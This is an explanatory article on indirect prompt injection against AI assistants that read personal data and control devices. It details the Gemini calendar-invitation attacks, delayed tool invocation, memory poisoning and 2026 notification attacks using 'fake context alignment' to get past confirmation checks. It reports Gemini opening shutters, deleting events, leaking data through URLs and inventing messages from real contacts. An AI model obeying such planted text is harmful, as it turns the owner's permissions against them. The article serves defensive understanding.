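# Prompt Injection Against AI Assistants That Can Read Personal Data and Control Devices

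## How assistants read private data and act on a device

An AI assistant on a phone or computer is a large language model connected to the device's controls and its owner's data. A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's new Siri all work this way. At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. According to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Siri fetched the match schedule from the internet, suggested dishes, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's old messages and drafted an invitation for a group chat, all without the presenter touching an app.

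To run errands for its owner, an assistant needs access to mail, messages, photos and the calendar, and much of that content comes from other people. A stranger can send an email that contains an instruction, and if the assistant follows it, the stranger gains some control over software that has the owner's permissions. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer.

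### One request, step by step

Suppose the user asks: "What is on my calendar today?" The model itself holds no calendar. What it has is a list of tools, which are functions it can call to read data or to act. The developer writes this list in advance and gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and the details it needs, such as a date. Google, in *Function calling with the Gemini API*, its documentation for developers, describes the exchange that follows as a loop. For the calendar question it runs like this:

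1. The application sends the model the question, along with the developer's instructions and the list of tools. Everything the model receives at one moment is its context.
2. The model outputs a short structured request containing the name of a tool, say "list events", and today's date.
3. The application runs that function. The model cannot run it, because all it produces is text. The calendar returns the titles, times, places and descriptions of the day's events.
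4. The application adds the returned text to the context and calls the model again.
5. The model writes an answer for the user, or it outputs another tool request and the loop continues.

An assistant acts on a device the same way it reads data. In Google's example, a user asks for the lights at "a romantic level", the model outputs a request for a brightness of 25 out of 100 and a warm colour, and the application passes those values to the lamp. Requests to read and to change something have the same format, and the model can issue several in a row for a single question. In larger products, a main model called the orchestrator often plans the request and hands parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home.

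### Where a stranger's text enters

In the calendar example, the user's question is harmless and "list events" is the right tool to call. An attack becomes possible when the tool returns the calendar's text, because anyone who can add an event, for instance by sending an invitation, can write part of that text. This makes it untrusted content, meaning any text or image that someone other than the user or developer could have written.

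When the application calls the model again, the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and the event titles. The model includes a title such as "Dentist, 3 pm" in its answer, but if a title tells it to look up the latest email and open a certain web address, it may respond with two more tool requests. The application receives these requests in the usual format, a function name and some values, with no record of which sentence in the context caused them.

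Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart, but a language model does not. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that inside a model there is only ever the "next token". A token is a small fragment of text, the unit a model processes at a time. Developers add labels that mark where the user's words stop and a document begins, and they train models to give more weight to the user's words. Both measures make an attack harder, but a label is only more text that shifts the model's prediction, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

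In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Google security staff Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) similarly wrote that current models do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. They added that the loop makes this worse, since each extra cycle gives planted text another chance to redirect the plan. An assistant that searches the mail, opens an attachment and follows a link runs that risk three times, compared with once for an assistant that answers from a single tool result.

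### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes experiments by Riley Goodside, who had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a passage from English to French. The passage included an instruction to print a taunt instead, and GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside's request warned that the passage might contain tricks. Simon Willison, a programmer, saw this as a security flaw because companies were already building products that pasted customers' text into their own prompts.

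Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never executes the text. Willison hoped that language models would get something similar. One GPT-3 variant already accepted instructions and input in separate fields, but instructions planted in the input still worked. Goodside tried wrapping the input in quotation marks and a fixed format, but another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, found a way around that too. These trials used a 2022 model, so they are weak evidence of how often a 2026 model would follow planted instructions. By April 2023, Willison thought a true equivalent of the SQL fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of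 language models. David C's argument is based on how language models work in general, and he concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

Goodside's experiments used direct prompt injection, in which the person typing is the attacker. The victim is usually the company that runs the product. When a recruitment start-up put a GPT-3 bot on Twitter in September 2022, strangers quickly got it to post absurd threats.

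In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker puts instructions in content that the assistant reads for the user, such as an email, an event title or a notification. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, and on their own test applications. Bing Chat could read whatever page was open in the browser, and instructions on the page steered it even when the text was invisible to the user. They also expected attacks in which an assistant reads an email containing instructions, collects personal data and emails it out.

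Indirect prompt injection is the form that matters for personal assistants. The attacker needs no access to the victim's device or account. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that a single poisoned web page or document can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it. Even a calendar invitation can carry the instructions.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse, such as giving a recipe for a weapon. An attacker sometimes needs both, but injection alone may be enough against a personal assistant, because the attacker is asking for ordinary things such as reading the inbox, opening a link or switching on a lamp. Brodt and colleagues note that no jailbreak is necessary when the model would carry out the planted request under benign conditions. Training a model to refuse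 dangerous requests therefore gives little protection against these attacks.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a related security failure long before language models. It tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded statistics about its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory. That directory also contained the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing information.

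Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the person running it, and could not keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate permissions for their own ends. An assistant fits this description closely. Its owner has allowed it to read mail and control the lights, and the author of an incoming email, who has no such permission, can use the owner's through the email. At Tymshare, the culprit was the person running the program, whereas the person running the assistant has only asked a question.

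Hardy's proposed system fixes the confused deputy problem in his compiler. A user who wants output in a certain file gives the compiler an unforgeable token that both names the file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler uses that token for the user's output and its own token for the statistics. This works because the compiler's code can specify which authority to use for each write. But once an email and a user's request are in the same context, a language model's next tool call depends on both, so a token can't be attached to the request alone. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

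He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Ordinary code outside the model can enforce this rule, much as Hardy's system did. But an assistant that followed it could do almost nothing for its owner after reading a stranger's email, and handling email from other people is a large part of why people want an assistant.

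### Data theft and unwanted actions

An injected instruction can cause two kinds of harm. Data theft, or exfiltration, moves private information to a place where the attacker can read it. An unwanted action changes something, for example by sending a message in the owner's name, deleting a file or unlocking a door. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical email assistant that could cause both harms with the same tool. One malicious email could make it forward the contents of the inbox to the attacker or send phishing messages to the owner's friends.

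A well-known test for the risk of data theft, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is whether an assistant combines three abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out. All three are necessary. Without untrusted content, the attacker cannot give the assistant instructions, and without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without a way to send data out, planted text can still make the assistant retrieve an old message, but only the owner will see it.

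An assistant can leak private data without appearing to send anything, which makes this step the hardest to notice. For example, planted text can tell the model to take a password from the inbox and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. Opening that address delivers the password, because the server records the addresses people request. If the address belongs to a link, the user has to click it, but if it belongs to an image, many applications load it automatically as soon as the answer appears.

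Willison listed fourteen products in which he had seen this kind of theft demonstrated between April 2023 and February 2025, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. The models remained vulnerable to planted instructions, so a new feature that can make a web request may make the theft possible again. Scientific American observed that a phone assistant with the new Siri's abilities combines all three elements of the trifecta.

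Causing an unwanted action takes less than stealing data. The attacker does not have to receive anything, so it is enough that the assistant reads untrusted content and can change something. Willison (2025) conceded in *Prompt injection* that his trifecta missed this case and welcomed Meta's rule as a way to fill the gap. Under that rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally.

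Willison later also objected to Meta's diagram, which marked every pair of properties as "safe". He argued that an agent combining untrustworthy inputs with the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that any sensitive system counts under the second property, so an agent without that property could change only inconsequential things. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading resolves the objection, but it makes the rule very restrictive for a personal assistant. A door lock, a thermostat and a messaging account in the owner's name are all sensitive systems, so an assistant that can operate them and read incoming mail has all three properties.

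Google divides the harms in much the same way, into "sensitive data disclosure" and "rogue actions", although rogue actions also include plain mistakes, such as emailing a project update to the wrong Mike. Díaz and colleagues state that the possible damage from a rogue action grows in direct proportion to what the agent is allowed to do, and can include physical harm.

### Ways in and ways out

Which channels an assistant can use depends on the permissions that the operating system and the owner grant it. These are the common ones:

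| | Channel | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| In | Email | Anyone who has the address can send text |
| In | Calendar events | The sender of an invitation writes its title and description |
| In | Notifications | They repeat words from messages that other people send |
| In | Files and web pages | The author, or anyone able to edit them, controls the content |
| In | The screen | It shows other people's text and images beside the owner's |
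| Out | Links | The address can carry private data once somebody opens it |
| Out | Images | As with links, but the application may load them unasked |
| Out | Messages | They can take data to the attacker or deceive the owner's contacts |
| Out | Apps | The assistant can open them, change settings or make purchases |
| Out | Home devices | Lights, locks and heating have effects in the physical world |

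Checking inputs by eye is a poor safeguard. Brodt and colleagues describe instructions written in a colour close to the background's, and instructions written in special characters that a model processes but most applications do not display. Images and audio can also carry instructions if the model accepts them as input.

Many assistants also keep a memory between conversations. If an assistant saves a summary of a malicious document as a supposed fact about the user, the summary returns to the context in later, unrelated conversations. Díaz and colleagues list this as a route to persistent attacks and ask that users be able to inspect and control what the assistant has stored.

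## Calendar invitations that took control of Gemini

In August 2025, three security researchers showed at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini operate the devices in someone's home. In a flat in Tel Aviv, they had put instructions in the title of an invitation, asked Gemini about the week's events and thanked it for the answer. According to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), the lights went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up at the same moment and the boiler came on, although nobody in the flat had asked for this.

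Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion in Haifa and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach describe 14 attack scenarios in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). The attacks targeted Gemini on the web, Gemini on mobile and Google Assistant, a voice assistant that also ran on Gemini. The researchers attacked the versions that ordinary customers used, but only on their own accounts. They recorded the attacks on video but don't report how many attempts they made, so outsiders can't tell how often a given invitation title worked.

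The attacker Nassi and colleagues describe needs only the victim's email address and a way to send an invitation, an email or a shared file. Preparing the attack takes a laptop and less than a day, and the planted text is mostly plain English. They stress how little is required because many security professionals regarded attacks on machine-learning systems as impractical. Much of the earlier academic work assumed that attackers had access to a model's internals, expensive processors and specialist knowledge, none of which is needed to write an event title.

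The scenarios fall into five classes, which differ in how far the planted text reaches:

- Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini tells the user during one conversation. The other classes of attack all begin with it.
- Long-term memory poisoning changes what Gemini stores about the user between conversations.
- In tool misuse, the agent that read the planted text also carries out the harmful action, for example by deleting an event from the calendar it has just listed.
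- In automatic agent invocation, text that came in through one agent causes a different agent to act.
- In automatic app invocation, Gemini opens another app on the phone, such as Zoom or the browser.

### How Gemini divides its work

Gemini has an orchestrator, which at the time ran on a model such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, and a set of specialised agents, each with its own tools. There are agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and Google Home, and others that look things up on YouTube or Google Maps. The Calendar agent, for instance, can list events, find a free time, create a meeting or delete one. The Utilities agent can open apps and web addresses on an Android phone.

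Google had built two safeguards into this arrangement. Only the orchestrator may start an agent, so the Calendar agent cannot start the Home agent by itself. Each agent's context is private, and the orchestrator receives only the agent's output. With these rules, a Calendar agent confused by a malicious event title should be able to do nothing worse than misuse the calendar.

The weak point is the Calendar agent's output. When a user asks about upcoming events, the agent returns a list that includes their titles, so a title that consists of instructions reaches the orchestrator even when the agent works as intended. Isolating the agents keeps the planted text away from the Gmail and Home agents, but the text still reaches the orchestrator, the one component that can start all the agents.

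### Delayed tool invocation

Yair later recalled in SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) that Google's protections stopped the orchestrator from instantly activating an unrelated agent in response to an indirect prompt injection. To get past this, the team borrowed a technique from Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red.

Rehberger had run into this kind of block in November 2023 while testing Google Bard, as Gemini was then called. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* reports that instructions planted in content such as an image could make the assistant call several add-ons in one go, including those for flights, hotels and YouTube. The assistant did not call the Workspace add-on, which could read the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google withheld this tool whenever untrusted content had entered the context. He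 also found that the block covered only the conversation turn (one user message and the assistant's reply) in which the content arrived.

He then wrote an email whose planted instruction applied to the user's next request. The user asked Gemini about the email, and nothing unusual happened. When the user asked another question, Gemini called the Workspace add-on, found a document about cats in the user's Drive and printed its text in the chat. In this technique, called delayed tool invocation, a planted instruction triggers a tool only after a later, innocent reply from the user.

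The delay works because the planted condition stays in the context for the rest of the chat. When the user next replies, the block no longer applies, since no untrusted content has arrived in the new turn. The planted condition then gives the user's reply a meaning the user never intended.

The consequences in 2023 were modest because Google had already blocked the use of images to send data out, so the document's contents stayed on the user's screen. Rehberger reported the behaviour to Google that November and warned that the impact would be high if Gemini gained tools that could write or change things. By early 2025 Gemini had tools that could delete meetings, launch apps and operate household equipment, and a conditional instruction planted in one turn could still trigger them in the next.

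### From an event title to an open window

The event title in Nassi and colleagues' window attack has four parts. The first is a fake marker for the end of a list of events, which makes the text after it no longer look like calendar data. The second claims that the user wants Gemini to act for Google Home. The third gives the action, written partly as a tool request, and a few polite replies meant to trigger it. The fourth is a fake marker that introduces the user's own message. Fake markers can work because the model has no reliable way to tell them from real ones.

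The attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker sends the invitation to the victim's email address, and Google Calendar adds the event.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings.
3. The orchestrator starts the Calendar agent, which calls its tool for listing events and returns the list with the malicious title in it.
4. The list enters the orchestrator's context. Gemini answers the question, and no device does anything.
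5. The victim replies with "thanks" or a similar word.
6. The orchestrator produces a request to the Home agent, as the planted condition specified, and the Home agent runs the command to open the window.

The attack worked without breaking any of Google's rules. The Calendar agent kept its context private and returned only its output. The orchestrator, which alone can start agents, started the Home agent in a turn that brought in no new outside content. This is an example of Hardy's confused deputy problem. The owner had authorized Gemini to open the window by connecting the window to Gemini, and a stranger used that authority by choosing which of the owner's words would make the window open.

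The severity of the attack depends on whether it opened windows or only shutters. Nassi and colleagues write of opening the windows and argue that a burglar could climb in, while Wired reported that shutters rolled up in front of the windows of the flat in Tel Aviv. A raised shutter lets people see in, a privacy harm that Nassi and colleagues also list, but it would not by itself let anyone enter. The same attack would be more serious in a home with motorised windows or a lock that Gemini can operate.

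### The other scenarios

The authors write that they demonstrated 14 attacks, but their text describes experiments for eleven. They support the other three with argument or with Rehberger's earlier work, as this table shows. The table lists the assistants that the authors name in their summary of the attacks.

| Class | Scenario | Assistant | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech | Google Assistant | Experiment |
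| | Unwanted advertising | Gemini on mobile | Experiment |
| | Phishing | Google Assistant | Argument |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Gemini on the web | Rehberger's earlier attack |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding events | Gemini on the web | Experiment |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Gemini on mobile | Experiment |
| | Switching on a boiler | Gemini on mobile | Experiment |
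| | Switching lights | Gemini on mobile | Experiment |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Gemini on mobile | Experiment |
| | Locating the user | Google Assistant | Experiment |
| | Streaming video through Zoom | Gemini on mobile, Google Assistant | Experiment |
| | Sending out meeting titles | Gemini on mobile | Experiment |
| | Sending out an email's subject | Gemini on mobile | Experiment |
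| | A worm that spreads by email | Gemini on mobile | Argument |

The simplest attacks only altered what the assistant told the user. In one, Google Assistant read aloud a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse, including a wish that the listener would die. In another, after the user thanked Gemini for listing the day's meetings, Gemini recommended investing in a Kickstarter project and supplied the link. These attacks need only the tool that reads the calendar, so restricting other tools would not have prevented them.

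Deleting an event required one agent and two of its tools. The user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, and after the next reply the Calendar agent removed one at random. The trigger here was any English word of more than two letters, so almost anything the user typed would have set it off. The same method also worked for adding events. A user could quickly undo either change after noticing it, but a missing meeting is easy to overlook.

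The boiler and the lights worked in the same way as the window, with a different command in the title. The paper gives the same text for the lights as for the window, which looks like a copying error, and Wired's account of the flat does include the lights.

The attacks that open apps go beyond what Google's own agents can do. They worked only on Android, where the operating system let Gemini launch other apps. To find a user's location, the researchers planted an instruction to open a web address they controlled. The phone's browser opened the page, and their server recorded the IP address, the number that identifies a device's connection on the internet. An IP address gives only a rough position, which the researchers describe as a neighbourhood or a town. In a separate scenario, they showed that opening an address could also start a file download to the phone.

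In the Zoom attack, the planted address led to a video meeting that the attacker had set up. After the user thanked Gemini, the phone opened Zoom, joined the meeting and began streaming the user's video. Gemini did not need camera access because Zoom had its own. The researchers repeated the attack with an email whose subject line held the planted text.

They used two invitations to steal meeting titles. The title of one instructed Gemini to begin its answer about the calendar with a web address, presented as a source, and to append the names of the day's events to it. The title of the other instructed Gemini to open that address once the user said thanks. The address belonged to a site that logs every request, so opening it sent the attacker the titles of six meetings, all test entries with names such as "secret meeting". Willison had described stealing data through a web address in this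 way, but here a tool opened the address in the browser, so the attack did not depend on the chat window loading an image.

A similar attack through Gmail needed one email. It leaked the subject line of one message from a particular sender by putting it in a web address. The study's introduction describes this as exfiltrating a user's emails, while the project site refers more exactly to the subjects of emails. An attacker could probably ask for more, since the Gmail agent can read whole messages, but the experiment did not show how much text a web address could carry before the method failed.

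### What the study argued without testing

The most alarming scenario in the list is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The email attack would send the victim's contacts and other data to the attacker's server, which would then email the same planted text to each contact. Nassi and Cohen had already built a worm for AI email assistants, Morris-II, but in this study they did not build or test one against Gemini. The experiment had shown that one subject line could be sent out in a web address. For the worm to spread, the same method would have to extract usable email addresses, the new messages would have to get past Gmail's spam filters, and enough recipients would have to ask Gemini about their inbox and then reply to its answer.

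Phishing requires less extrapolation from the evidence. Gemini had already displayed a Kickstarter link chosen by the attacker, and a link to a fraudulent login page would work the same way. The authors did not test whether people would type their passwords into such a page, but they expect that people might, because users trust Google's assistant more than they trust a text message from a stranger.

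Rehberger's memory attack used memory poisoning, which means planting false facts or instructions in what an assistant stores between conversations. Gemini keeps this information in a list called Saved Info. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how he uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it. Text planted at the start of the document made Gemini end the summary with a condition for saving certain "facts" about the user and a friendly offer to say more about Einstein. When he typed "yes", Gemini saved that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. Gemini later gave that age when he asked how old he was.

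Nassi and colleagues include this attack for completeness but did not demonstrate it again because Rehberger already had. Yair later wrote in a SafeBreach article that delayed tool invocation worked in 2025 for every tool except those with lasting effects, a limit the study does not mention. The team did not get Gemini to write to its long-term memory or schedule recurring actions. Yair suspected that Google checked those tools more strictly. The delivery method may also have mattered, since Rehberger uploaded a document and the team's text arrived through the calendar.

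The authors also warn of attacks that don't target a specific person. Someone could register a fake restaurant on Google Maps with instructions in its name, and that text might then enter Gemini's context whenever a user asked for somewhere to eat nearby. They call such a listing a digital mine but describe no test of one.

### What the victim had to do

An attack is often called zero-click when it needs no mistake or unusual action by the victim. Some press coverage described the Gemini attacks this way. Doyle (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, wrote that they worked "without a single click". The researchers instead call them "1/2-click" attacks. The victim does have to do something, because Gemini reads an invitation only when somebody asks about the calendar, but they argue that people check their meetings and email several times a day, so an attacker can simply wait.

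Most of the attacks required the victim to ask about their calendar and then reply in the same conversation with a suitable word. People who talk to a voice assistant may well thank it. Others read the list on the screen and close the app, and then the planted condition disappears with the conversation. The researchers could make the trigger broad, as they did in the attack that deleted an event, but they could not make the user reply. Nobody has measured how often people answer an assistant that has just read out their schedule.

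The victim might also notice the invitation's title, which is long, odd and in plain English. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* reports SafeBreach's observation that the calendar's interface showed only five events. An attacker who sent six invitations could hide the malicious one behind a "Show more" button, and Gemini would still read it.

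### Whether the invitation arrives

The attack requires the event to reach the calendar, which depends on a setting. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three options: adding every invitation automatically, adding only those from known senders, or adding an event only after the user has responded to the invitation email. Google introduced the known-sender option in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022), which defines known senders as people in the same company domain, people in the user's contacts and people the user has interacted with before. Under this option, anyone else's invitation still arrives by email, but it appears on the calendar only if the user accepts it.

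Google used this point to question how realistic the attacks were. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations. The researchers answered that they had carried out some of the 14 attacks with an email subject or a document title instead. Nassi and colleagues describe two such experiments with email (the Zoom call and the stolen subject line). The evidence for shared documents is weaker. Their summary lists Google Docs as the way in for the first four scenarios, but in the text the abusive speech and the advertising came from calendar invitations.

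Other sources support Wen's account of the current default. Brown University's advice to its staff calls the known-sender option a new default and warns that reverting it lets scammers add fake events to a calendar. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page from the scheduling software company Calendly, likewise describes a stranger's invitation as staying off the calendar until the recipient accepts it. Nassi and colleagues, by contrast, counted the default as a reason the attack would succeed, because they thought most people leave the setting alone. They also pointed out that Google warns that the stricter option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which might discourage people from choosing it.

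With the stricter default in force, a stranger cannot place an event on the calendar, which removes the easiest version of the attack. But much of the danger the authors describe comes from people the victim knows, such as a spouse or boss who wants to know where the victim is, a colleague after private information, or a former friend who plans a burglary. All of these would normally count as known senders. A stranger who has once exchanged emails with the victim may count as well, and anyone can still send the victim an email.

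### Google's response

The researchers reported their findings to Google, with their videos, on 22 February 2025 through its reward programme for security flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes and met the researchers online on 6 March. The 90 days ran out in May. On 13 June Google published *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) and thanked all three researchers in it by name. On 26 June Google asked them to print its reply in their paper. The researchers did not present the work until August.

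Google's June post lists five layers of protection in Gemini. Some of them bear directly on the attacks in the study:

- A content classifier is a model that screens text for likely injections, and it can miss some. Google was still introducing classifiers that would remove malicious emails and files before Gemini used them. Such a filter is meant to stop the planted title at step 3 of the window attack.
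- In what Google calls security thought reinforcement, the system surrounds the content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore other instructions. Like labels around a document, the reminders make an attack harder without ruling it out.
- Gemini removes web addresses that look suspicious and does not load external images. Removing addresses matters for the location, download, Zoom and data theft scenarios, all of which had to open one.
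- User confirmation is a step in which the user must approve an action before the assistant takes it. Google gave the deletion of a calendar event as an example of an action that may prompt one.

The remaining layer is a notice that tells users when Gemini has blocked something, with a link to an explanation.

In the statement printed with the study, Google says it has gone further than its June post described and extended explicit approval to a broad range of risky operations that involve Workspace data, several applications at once or the control of devices. This change most directly addresses delayed tool invocation. If the Home agent must ask "Open the window?" and wait for an answer, a "thanks" for something else is no longer enough to open it. Google also improved its detection of unsafe addresses and added a classifier. It then reran the original attacks, with many variations, in an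 internal test and reported that the defences held.

In his post on memory, Rehberger had similarly recommended that once untrusted content enters a chat, every sensitive tool should require confirmation for the rest of that chat. Nassi and colleagues proposed the same principle for operations that involve outside data. They also recommended that agents keep their contexts private and share only their output with the orchestrator, but this would have added less, because Gemini already worked that way and the planted text travelled through the output.

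Google's description of the study does not match its reaction to it. Its statement calls the techniques "theoretical", which is true of the worm, but a boiler in Tel Aviv did switch on. It also credits the researchers with helping to shut down a "novel" attack. The invitation titles and their effects on the home were new, but Rehberger had reported the delay they relied on about fifteen months earlier. Google had rated his memory attack, which used the same trick, as low in both likelihood and impact. After the 2025 report it set up what it called a high-priority effort, and Wen told Wired that the research had "accelerated" the introduction of its defences. The main change in the meantime was that Gemini could do more things.

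Wen also said that no malicious hacker had exploited the flaws and that prompt injection in the real world was "exceedingly rare". Nassi and colleagues, however, rated 73% of their threats as high to critical. Their experiments can't settle that disagreement, because they show what a prepared attacker could do to a cooperative victim but not how many attackers there are.

Some outside evidence suggests that the fix for the original technique worked. When Yair returned to Gemini, he again hid an instruction to open the window whenever the user replied "yes" or "thanks", and SafeBreach reports that Gemini refused every time. So he looked for another way in and found one in the notifications on the victim's phone.

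## Phone notifications that got past Google's fixes

On Android, Gemini can read the message previews in a user's notifications. Google's help page *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* suggests requests such as "Do I have any new messages?" When the Utilities agent fetches the previews, text from anyone who has just messaged the user enters Gemini's context.

Yair published his follow-up study on 3 June 2026, after Google had fixed the problem. According to SafeBreach, he put instructions in a message, in much the same format as the calendar invitations, and Gemini followed them when it read the notifications. The message could arrive through SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram or Messenger. The attack did not require a flaw in any of these apps, and Yair called the attack surface "effectively infinite" because any app that can send a notification could deliver the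 instructions.

A message is also easier to deliver than an invitation. Google Calendar's known-sender option keeps a stranger's event off the calendar, but it does nothing about text messages, and anyone who knows the owner's phone number can send them an SMS. Yair's attack could not reach iPhone users or people using Gemini on the web, because Gemini reads notifications only on Android, according to the security news site The Hacker News. It also required the phone's owner to have given the Google app access to notifications and then to ask Gemini for their messages. Nassi and colleagues had warned in 2025 of a variant that needs no such request, in products that summarise notifications automatically as they arrive.

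### False messages from real contacts

Yair could change what Gemini told the user without calling another tool. In one example, Gemini reported an error and asked the user to click to refresh, which is a standard way to get someone to open a malicious link.

He then made Gemini announce a message that nobody had sent. An attacker who knows the name of the victim's manager can plant text that makes Gemini report a WhatsApp message from that manager. Yair's example was a fake request to put research documents in a certain Google Drive folder.

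The attacker does not need to know the name of anyone who messages the victim. By the time the planted text takes effect, Gemini has already loaded the waiting notifications into its context, including genuine messages with their senders' names. Yair's text told Gemini to take the first real name it found and attribute the false message to that person. An attacker could therefore send the same text to many strangers, and each would hear the name of someone who had really written to them. The method requires at least one genuine message in the queue.

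Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) explains that people trust the false message as they would a real one from a contact. SafeBreach similarly compares messages with calendar events, which are less useful to an attacker. Messages from a manager often contain requests, but people don't expect one in an event title.

Yair expected victims mostly to hear these messages rather than read them. Someone holding the phone can read the notifications directly, so people tend to ask Gemini when their hands or eyes are busy, such as when driving. Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked* lists reading and replying to messages among the things Gemini can do on a locked phone, so a driver need not touch it. The driver hears a familiar assistant say a familiar name and can't compare the spoken version with the notification. Odd wording might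 not raise suspicion either, because Gemini summarises long messages and the listener doesn't expect the sender's exact words.

Earlier research on voice assistants supports part of this. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), a paper on giving consent by voice, reports a general finding that people have vague or incorrect ideas of how these assistants work, and cites work in which the use of speech correlated with trust. But SafeBreach's statement that a victim is "highly likely to comply" is a judgement, and its article describes no test on people unaware of the attack. The Drive example also gives the victim time to discover the deception, because a driver can't upload documents at the wheel and will find no such message when opening WhatsApp later to look for the folder.

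Gemini called only the tool the user had asked for, so it did not trigger Google's new confirmation steps. The main remaining obstacle was the content classifier, which Google said in June 2025 it had deployed. The classifier therefore either did not yet cover notifications or failed to block Yair's text, and SafeBreach does not say which.

### The check behind the "yes"

Opening a window required Gemini to call a tool, and Google's fixes blocked the attack at first. Gemini refused the old delayed instruction in 100% of Yair's attempts, though he does not say how many he made. He then looked for the conditions under which Gemini would open the window. It did so when the user directly asked, and also when the planted text made Gemini ask "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said "yes".

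Yair concluded from these results that Google had probably added a check on the user's last message and Gemini's last output. The tool could run if the "yes" made sense as an answer to what Gemini had just said. Such a check would explain why the calendar technique stopped working, since a "thanks" for a list of meetings is not agreement to open a window.

The check Yair describes does not account for why Gemini asked the question, and a stranger's text can make Gemini ask it. That alone does not help the attacker much, since a user who hears an unexpected question about the window can say no. The attacker also needs the question to be in the conversation without the user noticing.

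This account of Google's check was inferred from outside the company. The Hacker News presents it as Yair's reading of black-box tests, in which the tester can see what a system does but not how it works inside. Expert Insights and Paganini's *Fake Context Alignment* (2026) state it as fact. SafeBreach itself wrote "probably" and quotes no description of the check from Google. The results would also fit a design in which Google had trained the model to disregard planted conditions and added no separate check. A model trained that way might still accept "yes" after an explicit question, because that is consent in ordinary conversation. Yair's attack would work against either design, but the two would need different fixes.

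### Fake context alignment

Yair called his solution fake context alignment. Gemini's output contains a question asking the user to authorise the action, but the user thinks they are answering a different, harmless question, and a single "yes" answers both. Yair found two ways to do this and then combined them.

| Version | What the user hears | What Gemini's output also contains |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | A question in a language they don't speak, then a harmless one in their own | Nothing more, but the foreign question asks about the window |
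| Unspoken link | An apology for an error and a question about whether they are still there | A link on the screen whose text asks about the window |
| Combined | A harmless question in their own language | A link whose text asks about the window in a foreign language |

In the foreign-language version, Gemini asked about the window in Chinese and then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. Yair expected an English speaker to take the Chinese for a glitch and answer the part they understood. The unspoken-link version relied on Gemini skipping the text of clickable links when it spoke. A driver would hear only the apology and the question that followed, and say "yes" to show that they were there.

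The foreign question may make a careful listener hesitate, and it fails with anyone who knows the language. The link is silent, but a person who looks at the screen can read it. In the combined version, the user hears nothing strange, and a user who glances at the screen sees only a link in an unfamiliar script.

Voice also made a reply more likely, whereas the calendar attacks relied on the victim happening to give one. When Gemini's voice assistant asks a question, it opens the microphone and waits for an answer, so planted text that makes Gemini ask something also prompts the victim to speak. An attacker can repeat this over several turns. We don't yet know how many people would say "yes", but answering a question takes less effort than saying "thank you" unprompted.

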